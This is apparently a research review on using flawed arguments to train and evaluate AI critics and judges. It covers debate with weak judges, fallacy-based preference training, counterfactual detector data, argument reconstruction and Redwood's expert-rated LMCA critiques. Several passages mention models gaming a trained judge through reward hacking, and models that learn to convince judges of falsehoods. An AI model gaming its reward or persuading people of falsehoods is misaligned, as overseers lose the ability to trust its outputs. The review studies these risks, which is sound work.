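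Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks that work across many problems, and calls its result on training the critic inconclusive. Its critic models also had no private reasoning. They often raised several false objections before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

### When a critic helps the judge

A critic can help only if it has information the judge lacks and the judge uses it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on code and logic problems without training any models. In each of five pairings, a stronger model wrote a solution and then acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the stronger model defended its solution with no critic.

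The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 on correct solutions and its F1 on wrong ones. They also reviewed the judge's correct verdicts and recorded how often it had checked the solution for itself.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
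| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking for itself. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge often summarized the critique instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to tell whether the improvement came from the critic's advantage, the judge's checking, or the models' general ability.

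Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions it accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected hardly changed. The critic's first message provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

Elasky and colleagues, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a case where the critic helped the judge. A program had to construct a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected requests only when *s* was less than *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and judged the program correct. The critic gave the correct minimum and suggested testing *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, which the program accepts even though the sum must be at least 5. The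 judge checked this and changed its verdict.

In another case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when *n* was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks in which it wrongly listed the program as having a special rule for that input, and it confidently dismissed the objection.

The size of the benefit also depends on the comparison. A simpler judge prompt reduced the gain for the larger Qwen pairing from 14.0 to 7.3 points, partly because the original prompt had made the baseline worse. In a June 2026 update that added mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues found gains over the baseline in five of eight pairings. One of the new gains was for the gpt-oss models, whose judge scored 0.746 with a critic and 0.682 when the solver defended its own solution. But the judge scored 0.750 when it read only the solution, so the critic only made up for the harm done by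 the solver's persuasion.

A judge may follow the critic even when the critic is wrong. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which could explain part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were often accepting the critic's opinion without checking it. The high rates of checking in the table don't rule this out, because they cover only correct verdicts.

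A commenter on the post objected that a critic free to agree is more like a grading aid than an opponent. The researchers agreed that their debates were not adversarial. Their critic was not rewarded for attacking correct solutions, so the results don't show how well the same judges would resist a critic trained to win.

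## Arguments labelled by fallacy

Researchers who want labeled errors in ordinary arguments have mostly used fallacies, the named mistakes in reasoning that philosophers have cataloged since Aristotle. A judge can check the final answer of a mathematics solution, and a programmer can run code against tests, but an argument about whether cities should ban cars allows neither check. A judge who agrees with the conclusion still can't assume the reasoning is good, since bad reasoning can lead to a true conclusion, as it did in the VAIR solutions.

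### Three fallacies on one topic

A fallacy is an error in reasoning that leaves a conclusion without the support it seems to have. *Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) describes the traditional division into formal and informal fallacies. A formal fallacy breaks a rule of logic regardless of its subject, as in "If it rained, the street is wet. The street is wet, so it rained." An informal fallacy depends on what the words mean and on the context.

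The blog post *FIPO* gives three informal fallacies in support of the claim that AI is bad for the job market:

- Circular reasoning: AI harms employment because it is bad for the job market.
- Appeal to emotion: because of AI, millions of families will be out of work and struggling.
- Attack on the person: the people who promote AI are technology enthusiasts who are out of touch with the real job market.

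The circular argument uses its conclusion as its own premise. The emotional argument appeals to pity for the families but gives no reason why they would lose their jobs. The personal attack targets AI's supporters and doesn't address the job market. The post's sound argument gives a mechanism, which is that AI replaces people in manufacturing and office work by automating tasks.

These labels are not entirely clear-cut. The argument labelled "appeal to emotion" is also a prediction, and it would be a good reason to worry if evidence supported it.

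### Training a model to write fewer fallacies

Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, used fallacious arguments to teach models to write sound ones. They call their method fallacy-informed preference optimization, or FIPO, and presented it at the NAACL conference in 2025. It works as follows:

1. The researchers take 1,968 short arguments from an existing collection, each for or against some claim, and fine-tune a model to reproduce them.
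2. For each argument, ChatGPT writes four fallacious ones on the same claim and the same side, each of a different type. Its prompt defines the type and gives examples.
3. The researchers pair each of these 7,872 fallacious arguments with the original argument and record the type of fallacy.
4. They train the model to prefer the original, and at the same time train a small classifier, attached to the model's last layer, to name the fallacy.

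The arguments covered 13 types of fallacy, in about the proportions found in LOGIC, a collection of fallacies from educational websites. Faulty generalizations made up 18% and equivocations, which use a key word ambiguously, 2%.

Let *s* be the sound argument in a pair, *f* the fallacious one, and π the probability that the model gives to an argument for the claim and side in question. The preference part of the loss is

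*L*pref = −log σ(0.1 × [log π(*s*) − log π(*f*)]) − log π(*s*),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term shrinks as the sound argument becomes more probable relative to the fallacious one. The second keeps the model writing arguments like the sound one. The classification part is

*L*class = −*w*₀ log *p*₀(*s*) − *w*ₖ log *p*ₖ(*f*),

where *p*₀(*s*) is the classifier's probability that the sound argument has no fallacy, and *p*ₖ(*f*) is its probability for the correct type, *k*, of the fallacious one. The total loss is *L*pref + 0.3 × *L*class.

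The weight *w*ₖ is the share of fallacy *k* in the data, and *w*₀ equals the smallest of these shares. If the classifier gives the right label a probability of 50%, a faulty generalization adds 0.18 × 0.69, or about 0.12, to the classification loss, while an equivocation or a sound argument adds only about 0.014. Training therefore gives by far the most weight to recognizing faulty generalizations and very little to recognizing sound arguments.

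The arguments in each pair are much less closely matched than those in the flu example at the start of this report. For the claim that urbanization is terrible for the planet, the sound argument was "Urbanization increases pollution." The fallacious one was a false dilemma in which people must either keep urbanizing and destroy the planet or stop and hold back the economy. A model could learn from this pair to prefer short, plain statements. The researchers trained a separate classifier to distinguish sound arguments from fallacious ones. It was more than 95% accurate, but this may be partly because it recognized ChatGPT's style.

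### What happened to the fallacy rate

Each trained model wrote arguments about 400 new claims, and GPT-4 judged whether each argument contained one of the 13 fallacies. The researchers also tested Llama-2 on 100 claims from Debatepedia, a debate website. The trained models are small and date from 2023.

| Training | Llama-2 | Mistral | Llama-2 on Debatepedia claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating sound arguments | 34.5% | 32.5% | 58% |
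| Plus preference training alone | 28.0% | 30.0% | 63% |
| Plus the best other preference method | 26.0% | 27.8% | 44% |
| Plus FIPO | 17.0% | 19.5% | 45% |

FIPO halved Llama-2's fallacy rate on the first set of claims. The whole improvement came from faulty generalizations, which fell from 27.5% of arguments to 7%, while all other fallacies together rose from 7% to 10%. On the Debatepedia claims, faulty generalizations did not fall (17% before and 18% after), and the drop in the total fallacy rate from 58% to 45% is less than two standard errors.

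The weights seem to explain much of this. When every class had the same weight, the fallacy rate was 29%, no better than with preference training alone. With equal numbers of each fallacy in the training data, the rate rose to 37.5%, though that version had only a third as much data.

GPT-4's verdicts are open to question too. It labeled "Surrogacies are not safe" a faulty generalization, although the sentence is a claim with no reasoning in it. It found no fallacy in FIPO's argument on the same topic, which made the sweeping and doubtful claim that surrogates have no legal rights over their own bodies. A model can therefore lower the fallacy rate GPT-4 assigns it by changing how its claims sound.

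Mouchel and colleagues checked GPT-4 by showing people its verdicts and asking whether they agreed. The majority did in 95.5% of cases. But when people had to choose a label themselves, at least two of the three raters agreed on only 47% of the arguments. People who struggle to label an argument may go along with a label they are shown.

In a separate comparison that did not depend on fallacy labels, human raters preferred FIPO's arguments 46% of the time and those of the model trained only by imitation 23% of the time, with the rest ties. So the training probably did improve the writing. The researchers never asked the model to say what was wrong with someone else's argument, so the results don't show whether FIPO makes it a better critic. The researchers also don't report the attached classifier's accuracy.

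### Detectors that react to "therefore"

A fallacy detector reads an argument and decides whether it is fallacious. *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Singh, 2026), a student workshop paper from the ACL conference, starts with a detector trained on CoCoLoFa, a set of 7,706 news comments. The detector did well on other comments from the same set, with an F1 of 86.2%. But on 300 arguments taken mostly from Reddit, it wrongly labelled 64% of the sound ones as fallacious.

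The detector classified one sound argument as a fallacy. The argument was that studies show exercise is good for the heart, and therefore the writer should go to the gym more often. Singh suspected that the label was triggered by words such as "studies" and "therefore", which are common in both fallacious and sound arguments.

To correct this, Singh had GPT-4 write 703 contrastive pairs, each made up of a sound argument and a fallacious one that were meant to differ as little as possible. In one pair, both arguments start from the premise that a man hasn't eaten in 12 hours. The conclusion of the sound argument is that he is probably hungry, and that of the fallacious one is that he must be a terrible guitar player.

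| Training | F1 on CoCoLoFa | Fallacies caught on Reddit set | Sound arguments flagged on Reddit set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoCoLoFa only | 86.2% | 84.0% | 64.0% |
| With the pairs, each used once | not given | 100% | 36.0% |
| With the pairs, each used three times | 86.6% | 95.3% | 26.7% |

The detector caught more fallacies while raising fewer false alarms, so it didn't just become more lenient. The improvement was barely visible on CoCoLoFa, which resembles the training data, so a developer who tested only on such data would have missed it.

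The evidence has several gaps. Singh trained each version only once. Singh also chose the Reddit arguments and lightly reworded them, picking about 60% of the sound ones because they contained phrases that might fool a detector. The study did not compare the pairs with the same number of extra unpaired arguments, so the benefit may have come from more varied data. The pairs may also contain giveaways of their own, such as "probably" in the sound argument about the hungry man and "must" in the fallacious one.

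Changing the instructions also had a large effect. Llama-3.1-8B, a small general-purpose model without special training, flagged 54% of the sound arguments when Singh asked only whether each had a logical fallacy. When the prompt offered a choice between "valid" and "fallacy" and briefly defined both, the model flagged 9.3% of the sound arguments and still caught 98% of the fallacies, better than the trained detector on both measures. Many of its false positives therefore came from a tendency to answer yes when asked about a fallacy.

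### Do minimally different pairs help?

Singh's method comes from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid people to edit film reviews to make positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive, without unnecessary changes. One editor turned "one of the worst ever scenes" into "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Researchers call the original and edited reviews a counterfactual pair, because the edited version shows what the review would have said if the writer's opinion had been different.

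Simple models trained only on the original reviews treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. Editors had no reason to change those words, so in the combined data they appeared equally often in both kinds of review and no longer helped to tell them apart. Training on pairs also helped with other subjects, as a model called BERT classified Amazon product reviews with 85.1% accuracy after training on pairs and 80.0% after training on the same number of ordinary film reviews.

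The same approach did not work as well for reasoning. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested it on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models trained on 8,300 examples, a mix of originals and their edited versions, were about as accurate on new kinds of text as models trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. Models trained on the mixed set were less accurate when the researchers added the words "and false is not true" to sentences, which doesn't change the correct answer. The researchers suspect that the edits had strengthened a false association between negative words and contradiction.

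Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. Suppose a picture caption says that a woman's two children are eating pizza. The caption implies "The two children are eating something", but changing "eating" to "drinking" makes the sentence contradict the caption. If every pair of original and edited sentences differs only in the verb, a model can learn that only verbs matter. It will then miss the contradiction in "The three children are eating something", which a model trained on ordinary examples might have caught. Joshi and He proved for a simplified linear model that such pairs can do more harm than good when the edits cover too few of the features that determine the answer.

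In experiments, training on pairs made by inserting words, instead of on ordinary examples, raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%. But it lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 55.0% on edits that added or removed a negation.

Training on pairs that cover only a few types of fallacy could therefore make a detector worse at the rest. Singh's pairs covered eight types, and the detector still missed some fallacies, such as a plea to think of the poor children who would suffer without a charity program. The edits may also not need to be minimal. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) found in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that freer rewrites of film reviews sometimes worked better than the hand-edited pairs.

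### Reconstructing arguments instead of breaking them

Critical thinking courses often teach students to reconstruct an argument before judging it. They list its premises, including the unstated ones, and show how these lead to the conclusion. Take the argument "My neighbor's dog bit me, so all dogs are vicious." A reconstruction could be:

1. My neighbor's dog bit me.
2. If my neighbor's dog bit me, then all dogs are vicious. (unstated)
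3. Therefore, all dogs are vicious.

The conclusion now follows, and the weakness has become a premise that is plainly false.

Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, trained models to reconstruct arguments. They first had Claude Sonnet 4.5 reconstruct 3,175 arguments from debate handbooks, newspapers and other sources. A program checked whether each conclusion followed from its premises and removed unnecessary premises. Claude then checked that each reconstruction was accurate, complete and free of padding, and revised it if not.

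The researchers trained two base models (not yet tuned to follow instructions) on these reconstructions and then on each of seven tasks. The table compares them with the same models trained on the task alone. Scores are macro-F1 for quality, novelty and law, and accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task | Qwen3-4B: task alone → with reconstruction | Qwen3-8B: task alone → with reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
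| Argument quality (WebisArgQuality20) | 39.4 → 41.0 | 35.0 → 37.8 |
| Convincingness (UKPConvArg2) | 92.4 → 92.8 | 92.5 → 92.9 |
| Persuasiveness (WebisCMV20) | 53.8 → 56.0 | 53.3 → 56.7 |
| Novelty of a conclusion (ArgsNovel) | 52.0 → 52.5 | 53.1 → 53.4 |
| Finding the unstated premise (ArgRC) | 86.5 → 90.8 | 91.7 → 92.6 |
| Legal arguments (LegalArg) | 47.2 → 58.5 | 54.7 → 62.9 |
| Logical reasoning (ReClor) | 74.1 → 79.0 | 84.5 → 85.4 |

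Both models improved on all seven tasks, by an average of 3.6 points for the smaller and 2.4 for the larger. Legal arguments account for almost half of the total gain. Training on the argument texts without the reconstructions helped much less, so the reconstructions seem to have mattered.

The benefit was less consistent for models that already followed instructions. One such version of Qwen3-4B scored 65.4 on legal arguments with no extra training, higher than either model in the table. Training on reconstructions lowered that score to 61.8 but improved the model's results on five of the other tasks.

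The collection also included 297 deliberately fallacious arguments written by GPT-5.2. In a comparison using equal amounts of data, learning to reconstruct fallacious arguments made the larger base model worse on the four tasks tested, so the researchers left them out of the main training. They think the tasks contain too few fallacies for this training to help. Authorship may also have contributed, since they found arguments written by models less useful than those written by people. The result counts against the idea that adding flawed arguments always helps. But the models were learning to reconstruct the fallacious arguments, not to explain their flaws, and none of the seven tasks required a written critique.

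### Naming a fallacy is not explaining a flaw

"Most people think this policy is good, so it must be correct" is a standard example of an appeal to popularity. But if most of the hikers coming down a mountain say that the upper path is flooded, it is reasonable to conclude that it probably is, because they have just seen it. Both arguments rely on what most people say, so pointing this out doesn't show that either one fails.

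Philosophers who study everyday argument call a common pattern of reasoning, such as arguing from popular opinion, an argumentation scheme. Each scheme comes with critical questions that should have satisfactory answers if the argument is good. For popular opinion, the questions in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) include whether the majority has reliable evidence and whether it could be mistaken or biased. A useful critique identifies the question that lacks a satisfactory answer, which the label "appeal to popularity" doesn't do.

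In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) tested whether detectors recognize the misuse of an argument scheme or only the scheme itself. For each fallacious argument, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash write two sound ones on the same topic and of similar length. One used the same scheme properly, such as by citing a climatologist about the climate where the fallacious argument had cited a talk-show host. The other used a different scheme.

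A detector trained on CoCoLoFa flagged 16.6% of that benchmark's own sound arguments as fallacious, but 58.9% of the new sound arguments that shared a scheme with a fallacy. Its labels for the new arguments with a different scheme help to explain why. It gave them the original fallacy's label only 0.4% of the time, and the label associated with their own scheme 85.9% of the time. The detector had learned to recognize citing a climatologist and citing a talk-show host as the same kind of argument, but not to tell which source to trust. Three general-purpose language models with no training on these benchmarks showed the same pattern.

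This problem is hard to see in ordinary tests because they contain few sound arguments that resemble fallacies. Human reviewers found only three such arguments in a sample of 183 supposedly non-fallacious texts from four benchmarks. Some collections, such as LOGIC, contain only fallacies. Papadopulos and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing among LOGIC's 13 labels from 62.7% to 73.2% by describing typical patterns for each. The descriptions helped the model name fallacies, but a test without sound arguments can't measure false alarms.

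FIPO's results can't answer the objection, because its training and main measure both rely on the labels. Singh's first study partly answers it, since many of its sound Reddit arguments shared phrases with fallacies, and the pairs led the detector to accept more of these sound arguments. The second study used a stricter test, but its main detector had not been trained on the 703 pairs, so the results don't show whether the pairs would help. A detector could also pass this test by giving the right verdicts without explaining them.

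Reconstruction comes closest to an explanation, because it states the premise that a critic should attack. That premise is obviously false in the argument about the neighbor's dog, but in a serious argument about ethics or policy, a critic would still have to work out which of eight or so premises is weakest and say why. Only an expert could then judge whether the critic was right.

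## Expert-rated arguments in philosophy and AI safety

Experts can agree that a criticism is good even when they disagree about the conclusion it attacks. LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset from the AI safety group Redwood Research, relies on this. It contains arguments about philosophy, decision theory, politics and the risks of AI, with criticisms of each argument and experts' ratings of those criticisms. In August 2026, the team used some of the ratings to train a judge.

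### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) call a question conceptual if nobody has access to the true answer or an accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments. One of their examples is utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. Critics could object that our intuitions about an action often depend on more than its consequences, or that the theory breaks down when the amounts of good are infinite.

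Utilitarians and their opponents could agree that the objection about intuitions matters more to the theory and that the objection about infinity is harder to dispute. If the utilitarians had said at the start that their theory covers only finite cases, both sides could also agree that the objection about infinity is nearly irrelevant.

The dataset now has 560 positions, 1,461 critiques of them and 2,140 ratings of the critiques, according to Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. The positions come from books, blogs, students' coursework and other sources. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques, and other researchers rated some of the same critiques.

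Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven criteria:

- **Centrality:** how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes those claims.
- **Correctness:** how much of what the critique says is true.
- **Clarity:** whether a careful reader can work out what it means.
- **Dead weight:** how much of it contributes nothing to the criticism.
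- **Single issue:** whether it sticks to one objection.
- **Overall:** how good it is, all things considered.

Centrality times strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes, and raters start from this product when they choose the overall score. For example, one position is that elections should use approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because they then don't have to vote strategically. A critique describes a voter who likes two candidates almost equally but should still vote for only one. Cooper gave it 1.00 for correctness, 0.67 for strength, and 0.50 for centrality, since the position lists other advantages too. The product of centrality and strength is about 0.34, and the overall score was 0.35.

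The scoring rules separate a critique's strength, meaning how much it damages the argument, from its correctness. Adding a false claim to a good critique lowers its correctness but usually not its strength. A complaint that the position "does not justify its claims" normally gets no credit unless it points to a specific flaw. A fallacy label names a pattern of reasoning but doesn't measure how much that pattern damages the argument.

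### One position, two critiques

Many philosophers hold that no set of purely factual premises can prove a moral conclusion. A position in the dataset offers this counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows, and both premises look factual, since one reports a belief and the other says that certain beliefs are true.

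Two of the critiques are that a premise contains a hidden moral claim, but they concern different premises. The weak one is about the first premise, which contains the word "ought". But that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks, and someone who rejected morality altogether could accept it. The strong one is about the second premise, which has to mean, among other things, that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do if the argument is to work. That is a moral claim.

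Three people rated both critiques. The last column gives the scores that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the weak one.

| Criterion | Strong critique | Weak critique | Weak critique, rated by Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Strength | 1.00 | 0.00 to 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | 1.00 | 0.00 to 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Overall | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 0.05 | 0.9 |

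Opus 4 reasoned as if the premise made a moral claim, when it only reported that someone believed the claim. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict without thinking much.

### How far the raters agreed

To compare two sets of ratings, the researchers add up the differences between them, giving the most weight to the overall score. If Δ is the size of the difference on a criterion, the loss for a reasonably clear critique is

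0.5 Δoverall + 0.2 Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 Δclarity + 0.1 Δcorrectness + 0.05 Δdead weight + 0.05 Δsingle issue.

Identical ratings give a loss of 0. Opus 4's loss on the weak critique, measured against Cooper's ratings, is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73.

Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld both rated 209 critiques, and Oesterheld's average loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139. GPT-5, the best model at the time, had an average loss of 0.208. So the experts' ratings were closer to each other than the model's were to theirs, but the experts' agreement was far from perfect.

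In a separate test, four to six people rated up to 52 critiques independently, then spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements. Before the discussion, each person's ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127. Afterward, they differed by 0.058 to 0.069. People who talk for that long may converge for social reasons, although the researchers told raters to change a score only because of an argument, not because others disagreed.

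The best support for the dataset's premise comes from one critique. The raters disagreed about whether its conclusion was right, but after discussion they largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

Three large disagreements remained among the raters. One concerned a proposal that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The critique objected that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Overall scores for this critique ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether anyone proposing this would already have taken the objection into account. Another disagreement was about whether a thought experiment about freedom was intuitively convincing. The raters were a small group of colleagues, and the researchers acknowledge that other raters might have disagreed more.

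### Where the weak critiques came from

Language models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques in the September 2025 version of the dataset, and a disproportionate number of these were weak. The researchers generated many critiques and had their best model judges rate them. They then hand-picked some that the judges disagreed on and some that the judges rated highly, whether rightly or wrongly.

Most of the weak critiques seem to be honest attempts that failed, and Cooper and colleagues do not describe writing any to be weak on purpose. Training on these ratings therefore tests whether a model benefits from seeing better and worse arguments with graded scores, not whether deliberate flaws help.

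The selection favors bad critiques that current judges mistake for good ones. Inserted errors have a similar advantage, since CriticGPT's contractors looked for bugs that the current critic missed. But an expert still has to label each critique, which takes about 5 to 15 minutes even when the texts are short. At ten minutes each, rating 1,461 critiques once would take more than 240 hours.

It also means that weak critiques tend to sound like a language model, while the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. The researchers warn that a model could do well on the dataset by recognizing these styles.

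### A judge trained on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a blog post from August 2026, describes fine-tuning the open-weight model Qwen 3.6-27B to predict the overall rating. The judge reads a position and a critique and, without reasoning first, assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. Its rating is the average of the digits, weighted by these probabilities. If it puts half its probability on 2 and half on 4, its rating is 3.

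The training target was a bell curve centered on the expert's rating, so small errors were penalized less than large ones. This method needs only the ratings. Teaching the judge to reason in writing would have required experts to write out good reasoning for each critique, which takes much more work. But the resulting judge can't explain its scores. The untrained Qwen model was only slightly less accurate when it skipped the reasoning.

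The researchers measured how well the judge ranked critiques of the same position, not how well its scores correlated with the experts'. For each pair of critiques, the error is zero if the judge puts them in the same order as the expert. If the judge reverses them, the error is the difference between the expert's two scores, and if it ties them, the error is half that difference. By Cooper's ratings, reversing the critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument would give an error of 1.00, while reversing two critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 would give an error of only 0.02.

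Training reduced the judge's error on the test set in all five ways of dividing the data into training and test sets. On average, it closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8. The trained judge often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, though both Claude models could reason before answering.

The researchers trained those judges for three passes over the data, which turned out to be too few. On one of the five splits, they trained another judge for 12 passes, using 262 critiques instead of 343 because they set some aside for validation.

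| Test on one split | Before training | After 3 passes | After 12 passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translation | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

Longer training cut the original error roughly in half. The judge did better on critiques it had not seen, even though by then it fitted its training ratings almost perfectly, which is often a sign of memorization. The result comes from a single split of the data, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

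Most of the improvement came from recognizing bad critiques. On one split, the researchers looked at critiques the expert had rated 0.1 or lower.

| Who wrote the bad critique | Number | Original model's average score | Original model gave 0.9 or more | Trained judge gave 0.9 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| A person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

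The original model's 29% is probably higher than it would be for ordinary model-written critiques, because the dataset favors critiques that fool model judges. The zeros could also come from a judge that had become harsher, since the average expert rating in the 2025 version was only a little over 0.3. But general harshness can't explain the better rankings, because lowering every score equally would not change the order of the critiques, whereas marking down anything that sounds like a language model could.

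### What the rewriting test rules out

To test for that shortcut, the researchers had the trained judge rate rewritten versions of the critiques. If the judge had learned to recognize particular wording, its advantage over the original model should have shrunk. The advantage remained, and each rewritten critique got almost the same score as its original.

Results were less consistent on the Mandarin translations. On two of the five splits, the judge trained for three passes did worse than the original model. On the one split with longer training, the gain in Mandarin was about as large as in English, so the worse results may have come from stopping training too soon.

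These tests make it unlikely that the judge depends on exact phrases, but the researchers acknowledge that other superficial cues may remain. A paraphrase usually keeps a critique's length, the order of its points and its choice of objection. If models tend to make generic objections, such as that a position ignores competing values, the judge could have learned to give those low scores without checking whether they work against the position at hand.

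The original model's scores also barely changed when critiques were reworded, so its overrating of bad critiques did not depend much on their exact wording either. However, the reworded critiques may have been just as fluent and confident as the originals.

A harder test would keep the style and type of objection the same and change only whether the objection succeeds. The two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument come close to such a contrastive pair, because they open almost identically and differ mainly in the premise they dispute. The researchers could also have reported results separately for model-written critiques, where authorship can't indicate which ones are good.

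Another possible explanation for the gain is that training taught the judge the experts' rating conventions. The experts followed several pages of rules, while the judge's prompt was based on a short one that describes only the overall score. Under one of the rules, a critique is judged mainly by the plausible reading of the position on which it does worst. Giving the original model the full rules might have had some of the same effect as training, but the blog post doesn't report a test of this.

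### How much room is left

The public leaderboard for LMCA uses a simpler measure than either of these losses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a model's score as the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, the researchers estimate that an ideal judge would score only about 85.

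LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, and tests of logical consistency and decision theory make up 20% each. Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score in August 2026, at 73.6, compared with an estimated ceiling of 91. Perfect scores on the other two tests would have contributed 40 points, so its LMCA score must have been at least (73.6 − 40) / 0.6 = 56. Cooper and colleagues say the best LMCA scores were still well below 85.

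That leaves room for training to help, but models are also improving without it. Scores on the index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027. Training on a few hundred ratings helped a mid-sized judge catch up with a stronger model. The researchers did not train the strongest models, so it is unknown whether the ratings would improve them too.

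Developers may also want to keep the ratings for testing. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used 747 of the critiques, or 324 for some models, to test how well models rate arguments. The same test would not be fair for a model that had trained on those critiques.

A model that judges critiques better does not necessarily write better ones. The researchers suggest using the trained judge to reward a model for good conceptual reasoning, but they expect reward hacking to be a major problem, as it was for the judges in debate training. LMCA offers a way to measure the result. A model writes a new argument against a position, and a second model rates it after seeing the scoring rules and the experts' ratings of existing arguments against the same position. The researchers say these ratings are fairly accurate, but a critic trained to get high ratings from one model judge might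 also get undeservedly high ratings from another, so experts would still need to check some of its arguments.

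## Whether models learn to produce the flaws they are shown

A model trained on flawed arguments might learn to write them in addition to catching them. It could imitate the flawed text in its training data, or training could reward it for convincing people or judges of falsehoods. Developers could also build a model to write flaws, and someone could later use that model for another purpose.

Critic models usually read the flawed text but are trained to write only the critique, which gives them some protection against imitating the flaws. In most of the experiments on imitation, models were trained to write the flawed text itself, so the results show what can happen without that protection.

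### Imitating flawed solutions

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested how many flawed solutions a model can be trained on before it gets worse at mathematics. They collected Gemma-2-27B's solutions to competition problems that reached the right answer, and had it write others that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They then fine-tuned the much smaller Gemma-2-2B on mixtures of the two and tested it on 500 new problems.

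| Solutions used in training | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Written by people | 17% |
| Written by the larger model, all with right answers | 23% |
| The same, with 25% flawed solutions | 18% |
| With 50% flawed solutions | 14% |
| With 75% flawed solutions | 12% |
| Flawed solutions only | 8% |

The researchers say that models tolerate up to 25% flawed solutions, because training on that mixture worked as well as training on solutions written by people. But the small model's accuracy with that mixture was 5 points below the 23% it reached when trained only on the larger model's successful solutions. When trained only on flawed solutions, it scored 15 points below that 23% and 9 points below its result with human solutions, which was worse than the 12% it solved before any training.

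Failed attempts at a right answer did much less harm. The small model scored 19% after training only on the larger model's failed attempts. On easier school problems, it scored 40% after training on failed attempts and 38% after training on successful ones. A failed attempt can still contain mostly good steps. The researchers checked ten failed attempts and found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with the right answer, four were fundamentally flawed.

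One of those flawed solutions counted the ways to choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, with English and at least one mathematics course required. It counted each of the three selections with both mathematics courses three times and left out the six with only one, but still reached the correct total of nine.

These scores measure how often the model answered correctly, so they don't show whether it repeated the errors it had read. It may have learned the false formulas, or it may just have become worse at mathematics.

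### From wrong answers to wider misbehavior

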